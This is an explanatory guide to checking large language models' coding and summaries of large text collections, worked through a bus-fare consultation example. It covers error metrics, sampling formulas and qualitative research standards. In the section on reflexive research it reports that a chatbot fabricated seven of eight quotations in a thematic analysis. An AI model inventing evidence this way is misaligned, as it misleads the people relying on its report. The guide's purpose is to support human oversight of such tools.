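# How to validate AI readings of text collections too large to reread

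## What an AI reading of a corpus contains and how it can go wrong

Public bodies, companies and researchers often ask people to answer a question in their own words, and then have to summarize thousands of answers. In the traditional method, thematic analysis, analysts read a portion of the answers, list the recurring ideas, and then mark which ideas appear in each of the remaining answers. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work. The British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that had by then processed some 200,000 consultation responses, totaling over eight million words. A second British government tool has a waiting list and is due to be rolled out across government in 2027, according to its sign-up page, *Consult* (2026). These tools save officials time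 because officials stop reading every response, but this also means that no one will notice the tools' mistakes through routine reading.

The corpus is the whole collection of texts. A passage is one unit of the corpus, such as a survey answer or an interview excerpt. A code is a defined label that a passage either gets or does not get, and the codebook lists the codes with their definitions, rules and examples. A theme is a recurring idea in the corpus, which can serve as a code once someone has defined it. A distortion occurs when the AI's reading differs from the texts in a way that would change what a reader concludes. If a model miscodes 40 answers out of 20,000, those are mistakes but probably not a distortion.

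### Four products of one reading

Suppose a city's transport authority plans to raise the single bus fare from £2 to £3 and to stop drivers taking cash. It asks the public what they think, and 20,000 people write an answer. An LLM processes all the answers, and the authority gets back a list of fifteen themes, a set of codes for each answer, a spreadsheet of counts with comparisons between age groups, and a two-page summary. Most of the authority's board will read only the summary.

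The list of themes includes high fares, the end of cash and late buses. It omits the complaint of 600 people who change buses on the way to work and pay twice because the city sells no transfer ticket. The model put their answers under "fares too high". Later steps cannot recover the complaint, because a theme that is not on the list gets no code, no count and no sentence in the summary. The authority therefore never hears of a problem it could have fixed cheaply. Real tools also miss themes. In one of its tests, the Department for Transport had human analysts and the tool work separately on the same eleven questions. The tool found 124 of the analysts' 165 themes, or 75%, and 57% on the worst question. Half of the tool's themes matched none of the analysts' themes. Some of these may be real ideas that the analysts overlooked and others may be inventions, but the test could not tell which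 were which.

One of the fifteen themes is hardship, which the codebook defines narrowly: the respondent writes that they or someone in their household could not afford the new fare. The model applies the code too broadly, attaching it to "£3 is a joke" and "think of the pensioners", neither of which meets the definition. Civil servants who reviewed the transport department's tool similarly complained that it "read too much between the lines". Other tools more often miss codes that apply. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the British government team that built Consult, reports that reviewers of responses to a consultation on disability benefits added 19,047 codes to the tool's output and removed only 6,498. However, those reviewers saw the tool's codes before forming their own judgments, and it is easy to leave a wrong code in place when it is already on the screen.

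The third product goes wrong when the authority compares respondents under 40 with older ones. One answer in five describes hardship in both groups, but the spreadsheet shows 38% for the younger group and 22% for the older one. The younger group's figure is too high because younger people in this city write in hyperbole ("£3, I'm actually crying"), which the model codes as fact. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that if a model misclassifies one group's texts more often than another's, the error becomes part of every later comparison. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds that such errors can exaggerate a relationship or even reverse it.

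The summary can be wrong even if every code behind it is correct. By the model's own count, 1,800 answers mention cash, and 1,600 of those oppose the change. The summary reads, "Most respondents opposed the end of cash payment." That is true only of respondents who mentioned cash. The 1,600 who opposed the change make up 8% of all respondents.

This kind of error is hard to catch in a summary without numbers. In October 2025 the Canadian industry ministry, ISED, consulted more than 11,000 people on a national AI strategy. The ministry's AI-assisted report said that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but gave no figure. The technology news site BetaKit then counted keywords in the published responses and found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6% (*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*). A keyword count does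 not distinguish approval from objection, so these figures do not prove the report wrong. But readers would want to know that benefits and harms came up almost equally often, and they could not learn this from the report.

Summaries can also leave out disagreements and minority views. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, argues that the same report left out the disagreements over regulation in 32 expert papers. He compared the report with two chatbots' summaries of those papers, and officials rather than the AI may have left the disagreements out, so the case is suggestive at best. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs more systematically, using opinions from 3,000 Americans, and found that the LLMs' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. A smaller model trained on human ratings scored the summaries,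 but its scores correlated only moderately with those ratings (about 0.48).

### Counting the errors

Suppose people at the authority code 1,000 of the answers for hardship as a reference sample and, for now, that they get every one right. Comparing their code for each answer with the model's gives four possible outcomes.

| | People: hardship | People: no hardship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI: hardship** | 180 true positives | 120 false positives | 300 |
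| **AI: no hardship** | 20 false negatives | 680 true negatives | 700 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A true positive is an answer that correctly received the code, and a false positive is one that received it incorrectly. A false negative is an answer that should have received the code but didn't, and a true negative is one that correctly didn't receive it.

- Prevalence is the share of passages to which the code applies: 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The model's figure is 30%, which over the whole corpus means 6,000 people in hardship where there are 4,000.
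- Precision is the share of the AI's codes that are deserved: 180 of 300, or 0.60.
- Recall is the share of deserving passages that the AI found: 180 of 200, or 0.90.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.72. It runs from 0 to 1.

Plain accuracy, the share of answers on which the AI and the people match, is 86% here. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never used the hardship code would score 80%.

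F1 also doesn't show whether a model overcounts or undercounts. In the table, the model makes 120 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its count is 50% too high. If those two numbers were swapped, its count would be a third too low, but F1 would still be 0.72. Anyone who cares about counts needs precision and recall separately.

Published scores also tend to be averages over many codes, so they can be high even when the tool does very badly on a rare code, which affects few responses. The Incubator for AI computes F1 for each response and then takes the mean. If the tool assigns themes A and B and the reviewer wants A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8 for that response. The Department for Transport averages in the same way, which is why its blind coding test reported precision of 0.71, recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.75, although applying the F1 formula to the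 average precision and recall would give 0.79.

The age gap in the bus example comes from the errors in the same table. Suppose the 1,000 answers divide evenly at age 40, with 100 real cases of hardship in each group, and the model finds 90 in each. If 100 of the 120 false positives are in the younger group, the model counts 190 cases (38%) there and 110 (22%) in the older group, although the true rate is 20% in both.

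How often this happens in practice is unsettled, but the tests so far are mostly reassuring. The transport department compared its tool's F1 across age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language in 3,612 answers and found no systematic disadvantage for any group. Separate runs on precision and recall showed no consistent pattern either. However, its respondents came from an online panel, so they probably wrote more fluent English than the general public. The Incubator for AI found no difference in performance by disability. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports fairly flat error rates across demographic groups in three datasets, but it grouped the people who labelled the texts, so it doesn't show whether models misread some writers more than others. Even equal overall error rates can produce a false gap between two groups. If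 a tenth of one group's answers are false positives and a tenth of the other's are false negatives, the error rates match but the measured difference between the groups is off by twenty percentage points.

### Reliability and validity

The table assumed that the human coders were right. Analysts often can't be sure of this, so they check whether coders agree. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that a second coder, or a second run of the model, gives the same passage the same code. Validity means that the code captures what its authors intended. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who work with it. They call it a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, since coders may all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

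The hardship code could be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. A model run five times may give "£3 is a joke" the code every time. Two students whose codebook shortens the definition to "money worries" will agree with each other and with the model. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the usual statistics for agreement beyond chance, would be excellent, but the code would be measuring annoyance about prices. Poor reliability does reveal error, because a coder who gives the same answer a different code on each pass must be wrong some of the time.

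Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared the consistency of an LLM's scores with their agreement with people's own ratings. They studied 348 participants in the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation who had both written a free-text submission and rated their own concerns in a survey. In five separate runs, an LLM scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainable AI. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99 (the maximum is 1), but the scores' correlations with the participants' survey answers were 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

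Part of the gap comes from the wording, since the prompt asked whether the text talks about safety risks and the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not treat the survey as the truth, either; a trade association may have reasons to write one thing in public and tick another on a form. The study shows that near-perfect repeatability is not enough to establish that the scores measure how concerned people are. It does not show that the model misread the texts. The mismatch also differed by group. Business associations scored about one standardised point higher in their texts than in the survey, and public authorities scored 0.7 lower, so an analyst who treated text scores as measures of concern would misjudge the difference between the two groups.

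### Random and systematic error

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, separate two kinds of coding error. Random error varies unpredictably between passages, with no consistent direction, and comes from ambiguous texts and from chance in an LLM's output. Systematic error consistently goes in one direction. It appeared early in their own worked example, in which an LLM rated how specific students' study goals were on a scale from 0 to 2. Of the first ten conversations, the LLM rated seven higher than the experts did and none lower. In one of the seven, it praised the goal in its written rationale for being measurable and actionable, qualities the scale did not cover. Training can also cause systematic error. According to *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), LLMs learn the association between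 negative language and low ratings, and then rate too harshly where negative language does not go with a low rating.

A larger corpus cures random error, at least in a total, because slips in opposite directions cancel. It does nothing for systematic error. The share of answers to which the model gives a code is

AI's share = recall × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence),

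where the false-positive rate is the share of undeserving answers that get the code, here 120 of 800, or 0.15. That gives 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.30. The size of the corpus appears nowhere in the formula. With 1,000 answers the usual 95% margin around the 30% is about three percentage points, and with 20,000 it is about 0.6. The authority ends up with a very exact wrong number. The transport department's tool prints confidence intervals of this type beside its counts. They capture sampling uncertainty, as its evaluation explains, and would be just as narrow around a count that the model had inflated.

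Collecting more data only partly fixes random error. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers mention hardship, and a coder gets one answer in ten wrong regardless of its content. The coder will wrongly mark 80 of the 800 answers without hardship and miss 20 of the 200 with it, so the measured rate will be 26% instead of 20%. When a code is rare, even random errors inflate its count. Random error also weakens the measured relationships between variables. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, the true slope between two variables was 0.50, and random error in one of them cut the estimate to 0.29. More data would only make an analyst more confident in the wrong estimate. A systematic error that raised every score by one point left the slope almost unchanged at 0.49, but made the scores themselves uninterpretable. Whether an error matters therefore depends on which output of the reading someone plans to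 use.

### Which check reaches which product

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to check in full. Judging a model's reading of 20,000 answers by checking a few hundred of them is a modest example.

To test the list of themes, someone has to read a random sample of answers with an open mind and note what the list lacks. It takes less work to give reviewers a box for answers that fit no theme. When the Incubator for AI did this, reviewers ticked "None of the above" for 4.5% of responses, which it took as reassurance that no common theme was missing. But a theme as common as the 600 bus changers, at 3%, could be missing and still fit within that 4.5%.

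Blind coding, in which people code a sample without seeing the AI's answer, tests the codes and yields precision and recall. It cannot find a missing theme, because the coders use the same codebook as the model. The transport department's F1 of 0.75 is this kind of result, because human researchers had written the themes beforehand. Analysts can use the same sample to test and correct the counts. They can also use it to test a comparison between groups if it includes enough answers from each group and they tabulate the groups separately. Visible-answer review, in which people start from the AI's codes and amend them, is quicker and can check the same outputs, but reviewers may accept the AI's mistakes. Each sentence of the summary also needs checking against the counts and the passages, because the model could have wrongly written "most" even if every code had been correct. Running the model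 again tests only reliability.

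## Choosing the standard a good reading must meet

Suppose two analysts read all 20,000 answers about the bus fare. One reports that 4,000 people describe hardship. The other reports that many older passengers value the bus because it lets them go out without asking anyone for a lift, and see the fare rise, the end of cash and the late buses as threats to that independence. A recount could prove the first analyst wrong but not the second, because another careful reader might build a different theme from the same answers without either making a mistake. Anyone checking an AI's reading therefore has to decide first which kind of claim it contains.

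Qualitative researchers have not settled on one standard that covers both. Cena and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Criteria*, note the lack of agreement and add separate criteria for four methods to their general ones. Research on LLMs has the same problem. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Thematic Analysis of Unstructured Clinical Transcripts with Large Language Models*, reviewed 56 studies and found no accepted way of judging the results. About 40% of the studies relied on human review of the output, and 27% on automatic scores for how closely the model's themes resembled human ones. A cardiac surgeon they interviewed compared evaluating such themes to "shooting in the dark".

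### Content analysis

Content analysis treats coding as measurement. The analyst finalizes the codebook, two or more coders apply it separately to the same passages, and the analyst reports how far they agreed. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken call this agreement intercoder reliability (*Content Analysis in Mass Communication*). Hayes and Krippendorff hold that nobody should trust conclusions from coded data until the analyst has demonstrated this reliability (*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*). The programs listed in Neuendorf's *The Content Analysis Guidebook Online* make it easy to calculate.

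In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means one coder gives the same codes on a second pass. Replicability means different coders, working separately from the same instructions, give the same codes. Accuracy means the codes match a trusted standard. Krippendorff ranks stability as the weakest evidence and accuracy as the strongest, but adds that a trusted standard rarely exists. Rerunning an LLM tests only its stability. Comparing its codes with a reference sample tests its accuracy only to the extent that the sample's coders can be trusted.

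For a fair test, Krippendorff requires that coders not discuss the task, that they all receive only the same written instructions, and that others with similar qualifications could replace them. These rules exist because the test is partly a test of the codebook. Krippendorff warns that informal consensus and undocumented training inflate agreement. If two colleagues decide between themselves that "£3 is a joke" does not count as hardship, they will agree more often, but the decision will be missing from the instructions given to a third coder or a model. He also thinks two coders may be too few, since the coders should reflect the range of people who will have to understand the findings.

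### Writing and testing a codebook entry

The transport authority's first entry for hardship reads "money worries about the new fare". Two officials separately code 50 answers with it and disagree on 12. When they review the 12, they find that only one of them had counted anger about the price. They had also treated worries about other people differently, so they rewrite the entry.

| | First version | Repaired version |
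|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Money worries about the new fare | The respondent writes that they or someone in their household could not afford the new fare |
| **Include** | No rule | Paying only by going without food, heating or medicine: "I'd have to skip lunch to get to work" |
| **Exclude** | No rule | Anger at the price ("£3 is a joke"); concern for people outside the household ("think of the pensioners"); exaggeration with no stated consequence ("£3, I'm actually crying") |
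| **Borderline** | No rule | "I'll walk instead": exclude, because the respondent may be unwilling rather than unable to pay. "I'll walk instead, I haven't got another £40 a month": include |

Another authority could reasonably choose the opposite rule for borderline cases. If the count will set the budget for a discount scheme, missing people who are too proud to mention money may be worse than including a few who simply like walking. Either rule can be used for the test, as long as it is written down.

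The officials then need to test the new rules on fresh answers, with a coder who did not help write them. They wrote the rules around the first 50 answers, so good agreement on those would prove little, and they now share an understanding that a newcomer lacks. Krippendorff also suggests reading the codebook in reverse. Someone who sees only that an answer received the hardship code should be able to tell what the respondent wrote. Under the first version of the rules, the answer could have been almost any complaint about the price.

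A codebook entry that works for people may still need rewriting for a model. Dunivin (2025), in *Scaling hermeneutics*, describes a codebook for how the *New York Times* has portrayed the scholar and activist W. E. B. Du Bois. Researchers wrote nine codes, tested them repeatedly on random samples of passages, and revised them until human coders agreed well. Dunivin then tried the codes with OpenAI's GPT-4, and the definitions needed another round of testing and rephrasing. Asking the model to explain each decision raised its average kappa against the human codes from 0.59 to 0.68, and giving it one code at a time instead of the whole codebook raised the figure from 0.60 to 0.68. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and may gain less from either change. Rewriting a definition can also change what the code means, so the people who code the reference sample should work from the final wording.

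### Reflexive thematic analysis

Some forms of thematic analysis use a codebook much as content analysts do, but reflexive thematic analysis, developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, does not. In a 2023 article that Glessmer (2026) quotes, Braun and Clarke describe the researcher's subjectivity as a resource and "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". An analyst who grew up in a household without a car may notice things in the bus answers that a driver would miss. The analyst is expected to use that background and to be reflexive about it, which means examining it and telling the reader about it. Codes change as the analyst's understanding develops. One person can do all the coding, and a second person's agreement would show only that the two read alike.

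Braun and Clarke also expect more from a theme than most AI tools deliver. They distinguish a topic summary, which collects whatever people said about a subject, from a theme with a central idea. "Good experiences of healthcare" is a topic summary, whereas "validation of my personhood" makes a point about what those experiences meant to patients. A theme that the analyst could have written before reading anything is a warning sign. Anyone who knew the city's buses and had seen the consultation question could have guessed the model's "high fares", "end of cash" and "late buses", but they could not have guessed the second analyst's theme about independence.

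A reader can still object to a reflexive analysis because the quoted passages don't support the theme, the analyst never explained how the theme emerged, or a quotation is wrong, but a low kappa would not be a valid objection.

### Lincoln and Guba's criteria

Many qualitative researchers use a broader set of four criteria from *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), by the education researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba. Lincoln and Guba proposed them to replace validity, reliability and objectivity, which they thought suited experiments better than interviews.

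Credibility means the account fits what the participants meant. Researchers support it by spending a long time with the material, comparing sources or analysts, and searching for contrary cases. For the independence theme, those cases would include older passengers who welcome card payment. Researchers also use member checking, which means showing participants the findings and asking whether they recognize their own views. Transferability means readers know enough about the setting to judge whether the findings apply elsewhere. The authority's report should therefore describe who answered, because 20,000 volunteers may differ a good deal from the city's passengers.

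Dependability means that the process was consistent and that an outsider could inspect it. With an LLM, this requires a record of the prompt, the settings and the exact model version, since a supplier can change a model without changing its name. Confirmability means that the findings come from the texts rather than from the analyst's preferences. It is supported mainly by an audit trail, which links each claim back through the codes to the passages. Anyone who followed the trail for the summary's sentence about cash would see that "most" was wrong.

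The criteria have no pass mark, which makes them flexible and also easy to claim. An audit trail that nobody follows protects no one.

### Whether coders should have to agree

Lincoln and Guba's criteria allow intercoder reliability but don't require it. UCSB Library's *Intro to Intercoder Reliability* (2025), a guide for researchers, presents agreement between coders as support for credibility, dependability and confirmability. Others doubt that it belongs in qualitative work at all. *The use of intercoder reliability in qualitative interview data analysis*, an article on interview studies in science education, raises the underlying question of whether two researchers should find the same codes in a transcript or give different accounts of it.

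O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge the controversy but say that testing agreement makes coding more systematic and transparent, gets team members to discuss how they read the texts, and helps persuade outsiders. The hardship entry is an example of the benefit to team discussion, because the two officials didn't know they disagreed about anger until they coded separately.

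Critics reply that the test presumes a single right reading. Coders can also agree for bad reasons, as when a junior researcher defers to a senior colleague or two coders trade concessions. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, objects to agreement statistics that cover only the team that wrote the codebook. Such statistics show that team members understand one another, but not that anyone else could apply the codes, so they risk "creating the illusion of rigor".

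Halpin's objection matters for AI because this kind of agreement is easy to produce with a model. An official can adjust the prompt until the model's codes match their own on 100 answers, then report an excellent kappa. The objection about a single right reading matters much less if the authority wants a count, since "4,000 people describe hardship" is meaningful only if hardship means the same thing in every answer. That objection is decisive for the independence theme, where the authority wants an insight and two good analysts may reach different ones.

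### The dispute over generative AI in reflexive research

Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) wrote the open letter *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. They argue that an LLM predicts text statistically and cannot make meaning, and that reflexive analysis needs a person who interprets from a particular position and reflects on it. They also object to the technology's harm to the environment and to the workers behind it. They consider generative AI inappropriate in every phase of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. They do not extend this judgement to content analysis, which they describe as a word-counting technique that can be automated. Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, advise against generative AI in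 qualitative research generally, partly because users cannot see how a model reaches its output.

Several replies accept much of the letter but reject the ban. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, compare generative AI to the software that qualitative researchers already use, and consider it legitimate when the researcher controls it closely. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and the environment but wants to distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis. *From bullshit to friction* grants that LLMs are incapable of reflexive analysis but still sees a use for them as partners in dialogue. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, point out that "generative AI" covers many different models, some of which researchers can run and configure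 themselves. All these replies depend on a person remaining in charge of the interpretation.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, thinks it is unproductive to argue about whether a machine understands, and would rather test whether a person and a model together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. In an earlier test, described in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to analyze five existing datasets. For one dataset, from a study of 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners, Copilot produced themes only about the parents and fabricated seven of its eight quotations.

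De Paoli reanalyzed that dataset with GPT-4o, giving it one interview at a time and splitting the analysis into steps. This produced themes for both groups, and De Paoli traced all 21 quotations in a sample back to the transcripts. The result is a good reason not to generalize from the Copilot failure to all LLMs. It is weaker evidence that the new procedure works, because De Paoli changed the model as well as the procedure, and finding no fabrications among 21 quotations is compatible with a fabrication rate above 10%. In four of the 21, the model had also left out some of the speaker's words, and the paper's example doesn't mark the omission.

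Better results of this kind would not refute the letter. Its signatories think the quality of a reflexive analysis depends on who does the interpreting, so an identical text from a machine would still not qualify. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, misses this when citing a study in which an AI reached 96% agreement with experts on 371 classroom transcripts. That would impress a content analyst, but Braun and Clarke do not accept agreement as a test. Goh, who runs a company that sells AI analysis to qualitative researchers, makes a better argument from the cases where the AI and the experts disagreed. One disagreement prompted the researchers to reconsider what they counted as evidence in a child's reasoning, so people were still doing the reflecting.

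Keeping a person in charge takes a lot of reading when the corpus is very large. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, asked 25 software-engineering researchers to discuss a workflow in which people read the material before any model sees it, then check the model's codes and themes at each stage. Yi and colleagues observe that most existing approaches still require people to review the full transcripts, which severely limits their scale. The transport authority has 20,000 answers and does not plan to read them all. It can let a model suggest themes and have an analyst explore them in the passages, but it should not call the result reflexive thematic analysis, whichever side is right about machines and meaning. The objection about environmental and labor harms is separate and would stand even if the model's reading were perfect.

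### Matching the check to the purpose

The authority may need more than one standard for the same corpus, because it will use the answers in different ways. Decisions about individual people need the strictest standard. Suppose the authority gives a discounted pass to everyone whose answer received the hardship code. At the error rates in the reference sample, the model would miss 400 of the 4,000 people in hardship and give passes to 2,400 people who had described none. The authority can use those rates to correct a count, but not to identify the 400. Checking the 6,000 answers that received the code wouldn't find them either, because they are among the other 14,000. Letting people apply for the pass themselves would be better.

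| Purpose | Example | Standard | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How many respondents describe hardship? | Content analysis | Test the codebook with a new coder; blind-code a random sample; report agreement, precision and recall |
| Exploring | What does the bus mean to older passengers? | Lincoln and Guba's criteria, or reflexive thematic analysis if an analyst reads and interprets the texts | Read a sample without the AI's themes; search for contrary cases; follow the audit trail from each claim to the passages |
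| Informing a decision about a person | Who should get a discounted pass? | Accuracy in every case, not just on average | Have someone read the person's full answer, whether or not the AI gave it the code; let the person see and correct the reading |

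## Deciding which passages to check and how many

The transport authority can have people read a few hundred of its 20,000 answers, and an official has to pick which ones. The first 300 in the file are the easiest to reach, but they arrived on the first day, perhaps from a campaign group whose members were ready. If those are coded well, the official may trust the rest too much. The answers quoted in the AI's summary are also easy to find, but they were included because they fit the summary. Some tools attach a confidence score to each code, so the official could also read the answers with the lowest scores, where mistakes are most likely.

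None of these selections can be used to estimate the error rate for the whole corpus, but a simple random sample can. Every answer is equally likely to be chosen, so the sample's error rate differs from the corpus's only by chance, and the official can calculate how large that difference is likely to be. Drawing the sample takes a few minutes. The official numbers all the answers, uses a random number generator to choose among them, and records the generator's starting value so that someone else can draw the same sample.

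### What a chosen sample cannot show

Suppose the AI gave a code to 400 of 20,000 answers and officials check all 400. They now know the AI's precision exactly, but they have learned nothing about what it missed. They would have seen the same 400 answers whether none or all of the other 19,600 deserved the code. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, without labels from outside the AI's selection, the only limit on missed passages that holds for every possible corpus is the number of passages left out, which here is 19,600.

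Checking only low-confidence passages tends to underestimate accuracy across the whole dataset, because those passages are the doubtful ones. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) studies software that extracts facts from clinical trial documents. Human experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence scores and upheld the LLM's decision on 35, or about 87%. They also reviewed 24 items drawn at random from the rest and upheld all 24. The random sample gives a better estimate, but it is very small. If 10% of the remaining items were wrong, a random 24 would still contain no errors about one time in twelve. The study concludes from the two figures that its labels are about as accurate as fully manual ones, but 24 random items are too few to support that.

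Hard cases are still worth reading because they show where the codebook is unclear. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in LLMs, had two people code 80 responses chosen for their difficulty and a second sample that mixed ordinary and awkward responses. The paper states that these samples test the quality of the coding and do not show how common anything is in the population.

A sample can favor hard cases and still be used to estimate an error rate, provided every passage has a known chance of being selected, however small. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes three ways of choosing texts for people to code. One is simple random sampling. Another takes the texts with the lowest confidence scores, so a text the LLM got wrong with high confidence can never enter the sample. The third trains a small model to predict which texts the LLM has miscoded, samples in proportion to the predicted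 error, and mixes in 10% uniform random sampling. That 10% gives every text a chance of selection, so the analyst can correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each text by the inverse of its chance. A text with a 1 in 10 chance, for example, counts as ten texts. *Metric Match* (2026), which proposes its own way of picking texts, notes that corrections for a model's bias still usually start from a random subset. A random subset is the safer choice for an authority without a statistician.

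### The chance of missing something

If a theme appears in a share *p* of the answers, one randomly drawn answer lacks it with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* randomly drawn answers all lack it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the theme at least once, the authority needs this to be 0.05 or less, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a theme in 5% of answers, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 answers are enough. For a theme in 1% of answers, it is 298.1, so the authority needs 299. The complaint from the 600 people who pay twice because they change buses appears in 3% of answers, so a random sample of 99 would probably have included it.

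The formula is exact only if each answer goes back into the pile before the next draw. Officials don't normally read the same answer twice, so their chance of missing the theme is slightly lower than the formula gives. The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus. Reading 59 answers gives essentially the same chance of finding a 5% theme in 20,000 answers as in two million.

Corpus size also has little effect on the sample needed to estimate accuracy. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a guide for linguists, recommends checking enough passages to measure the LLM's accuracy to within one percentage point. The sample size is *n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*), where *N* is the number of passages in the corpus and *n*₀ is the sample an infinitely large corpus would need. If the expected accuracy is 96%, *n*₀ is 1,475. The authority would then need to check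 1,374 of its 20,000 answers, while a corpus fifty times as large would need a sample of 1,473. For a rare code, though, precision and recall are still more useful than accuracy.

The detection formula assumes that readers recognize the theme whenever they see it. If they notice only four of every five answers that contain a 5% theme, it is in effect a 4% theme, and they need to read 74 answers instead of 59. One sighting may also be too few, because a single complaint about paying twice looks like an individual grievance. An official might want to see three such answers before calling it a theme. For a 95% chance of three sightings of a 3% theme, the authority would have to read 208 answers instead of 99.

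### The rule of three

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the error rate when a check finds no errors. Suppose officials check 300 random codes and find none wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

When *n* random checks turn up no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. This shortcut works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder addressed to surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. By this rule, if a surgeon has done 30 operations without a death, the death rate could still be up to 10%.

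Finding no errors in a sample of 30 of the AI's codes is still compatible with 2,000 wrong codes in 20,000. The rule of three applies only when the check finds no errors. With one error in 300, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and with two it rises to about 2.1%.

### Several themes at once

The authority has a list of fifteen themes and would like a sample that includes all of them. Fifty-nine answers are too few. If each theme appears in 5% of answers, each has a 4.8% chance of being absent from the sample. The chance that at least one of the fifteen is absent is just over half, assuming the themes occur independently.

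By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For fifteen themes, each in 5% of answers, the chance that a random sample of *n* answers misses at least one theme is therefore at most 15 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 112. The bound holds however the themes overlap, so the calculation doesn't require knowing whether people who complain about fares also tend to complain about late buses.

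| Share of answers with the theme | To see one theme at least once | To see one theme at least three times | To see each of 15 such themes at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 61 | 55 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 | 112 |
| 3% | 99 | 208 | 188 |
| 2% | 149 | 313 | 283 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 | 568 |

*Random answers needed for a 95% chance*

The Department for Transport used simulations to arrive at a similar number. People who use its consultation tool check the AI's list of themes by reading a random sample of responses, and they wanted to know how many to read. The department simulated 200,000 reviews of imaginary consultations, varying the number of responses, the number of themes, how the themes were spread across responses and how many responses the reviewers read. It counted a review as a success if the reviewers found at least 95% of the true themes. It then fitted a logistic regression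 that predicts success from these features and built the result into a calculator. For 5,000 responses, fifteen themes, a minimum prevalence of 5% and at most five themes per response, the calculator gives a recommended sample size of 120 responses.

The closeness of 120 and 112 suggests that the simulation contains no serious mistake. The union bound depends far more on the minimum prevalence than on the number of themes. Doubling the number of themes to thirty raises the bound only from 112 to 125. This is fortunate, because users have to guess the number of themes, partly from the AI's own list, and would guess too low if the AI missed themes. Lowering the minimum prevalence to 3% raises the bound to 188, and lowering it to 1% raises the bound to 568.

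The 5% minimum comes from a market research firm's suggestion about when a category counts as a main theme, and the department warns that the results are sensitive to it. The calculator therefore gives no assurance about rarer themes. The bus changers, at 3%, would have fallen below the minimum. In the department's live pilots, the final lists contained 480 main themes and 749 rare ones, which it calls "golden insights". A public body with a legal duty to consider every substantive objection needs to choose a lower minimum or accept that its sample isn't designed to find them all.

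### Saturation

The department treats the calculator's answer as a starting point. If reviewers find themes that the AI missed, they keep reading until they judge that they have reached saturation, the point where more responses add no new themes. Qualitative researchers have long used saturation to decide when a codebook is complete. The department's guidance for human analysts recommends building a codebook from 100 to 200 responses, although published studies have used fewer and more.

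The advantage of saturation over a number fixed in advance is that the sample size depends on the texts. A reader may find no new ideas after 60 short answers about one bus fare, but still be finding them after 300 long submissions about national transport policy.

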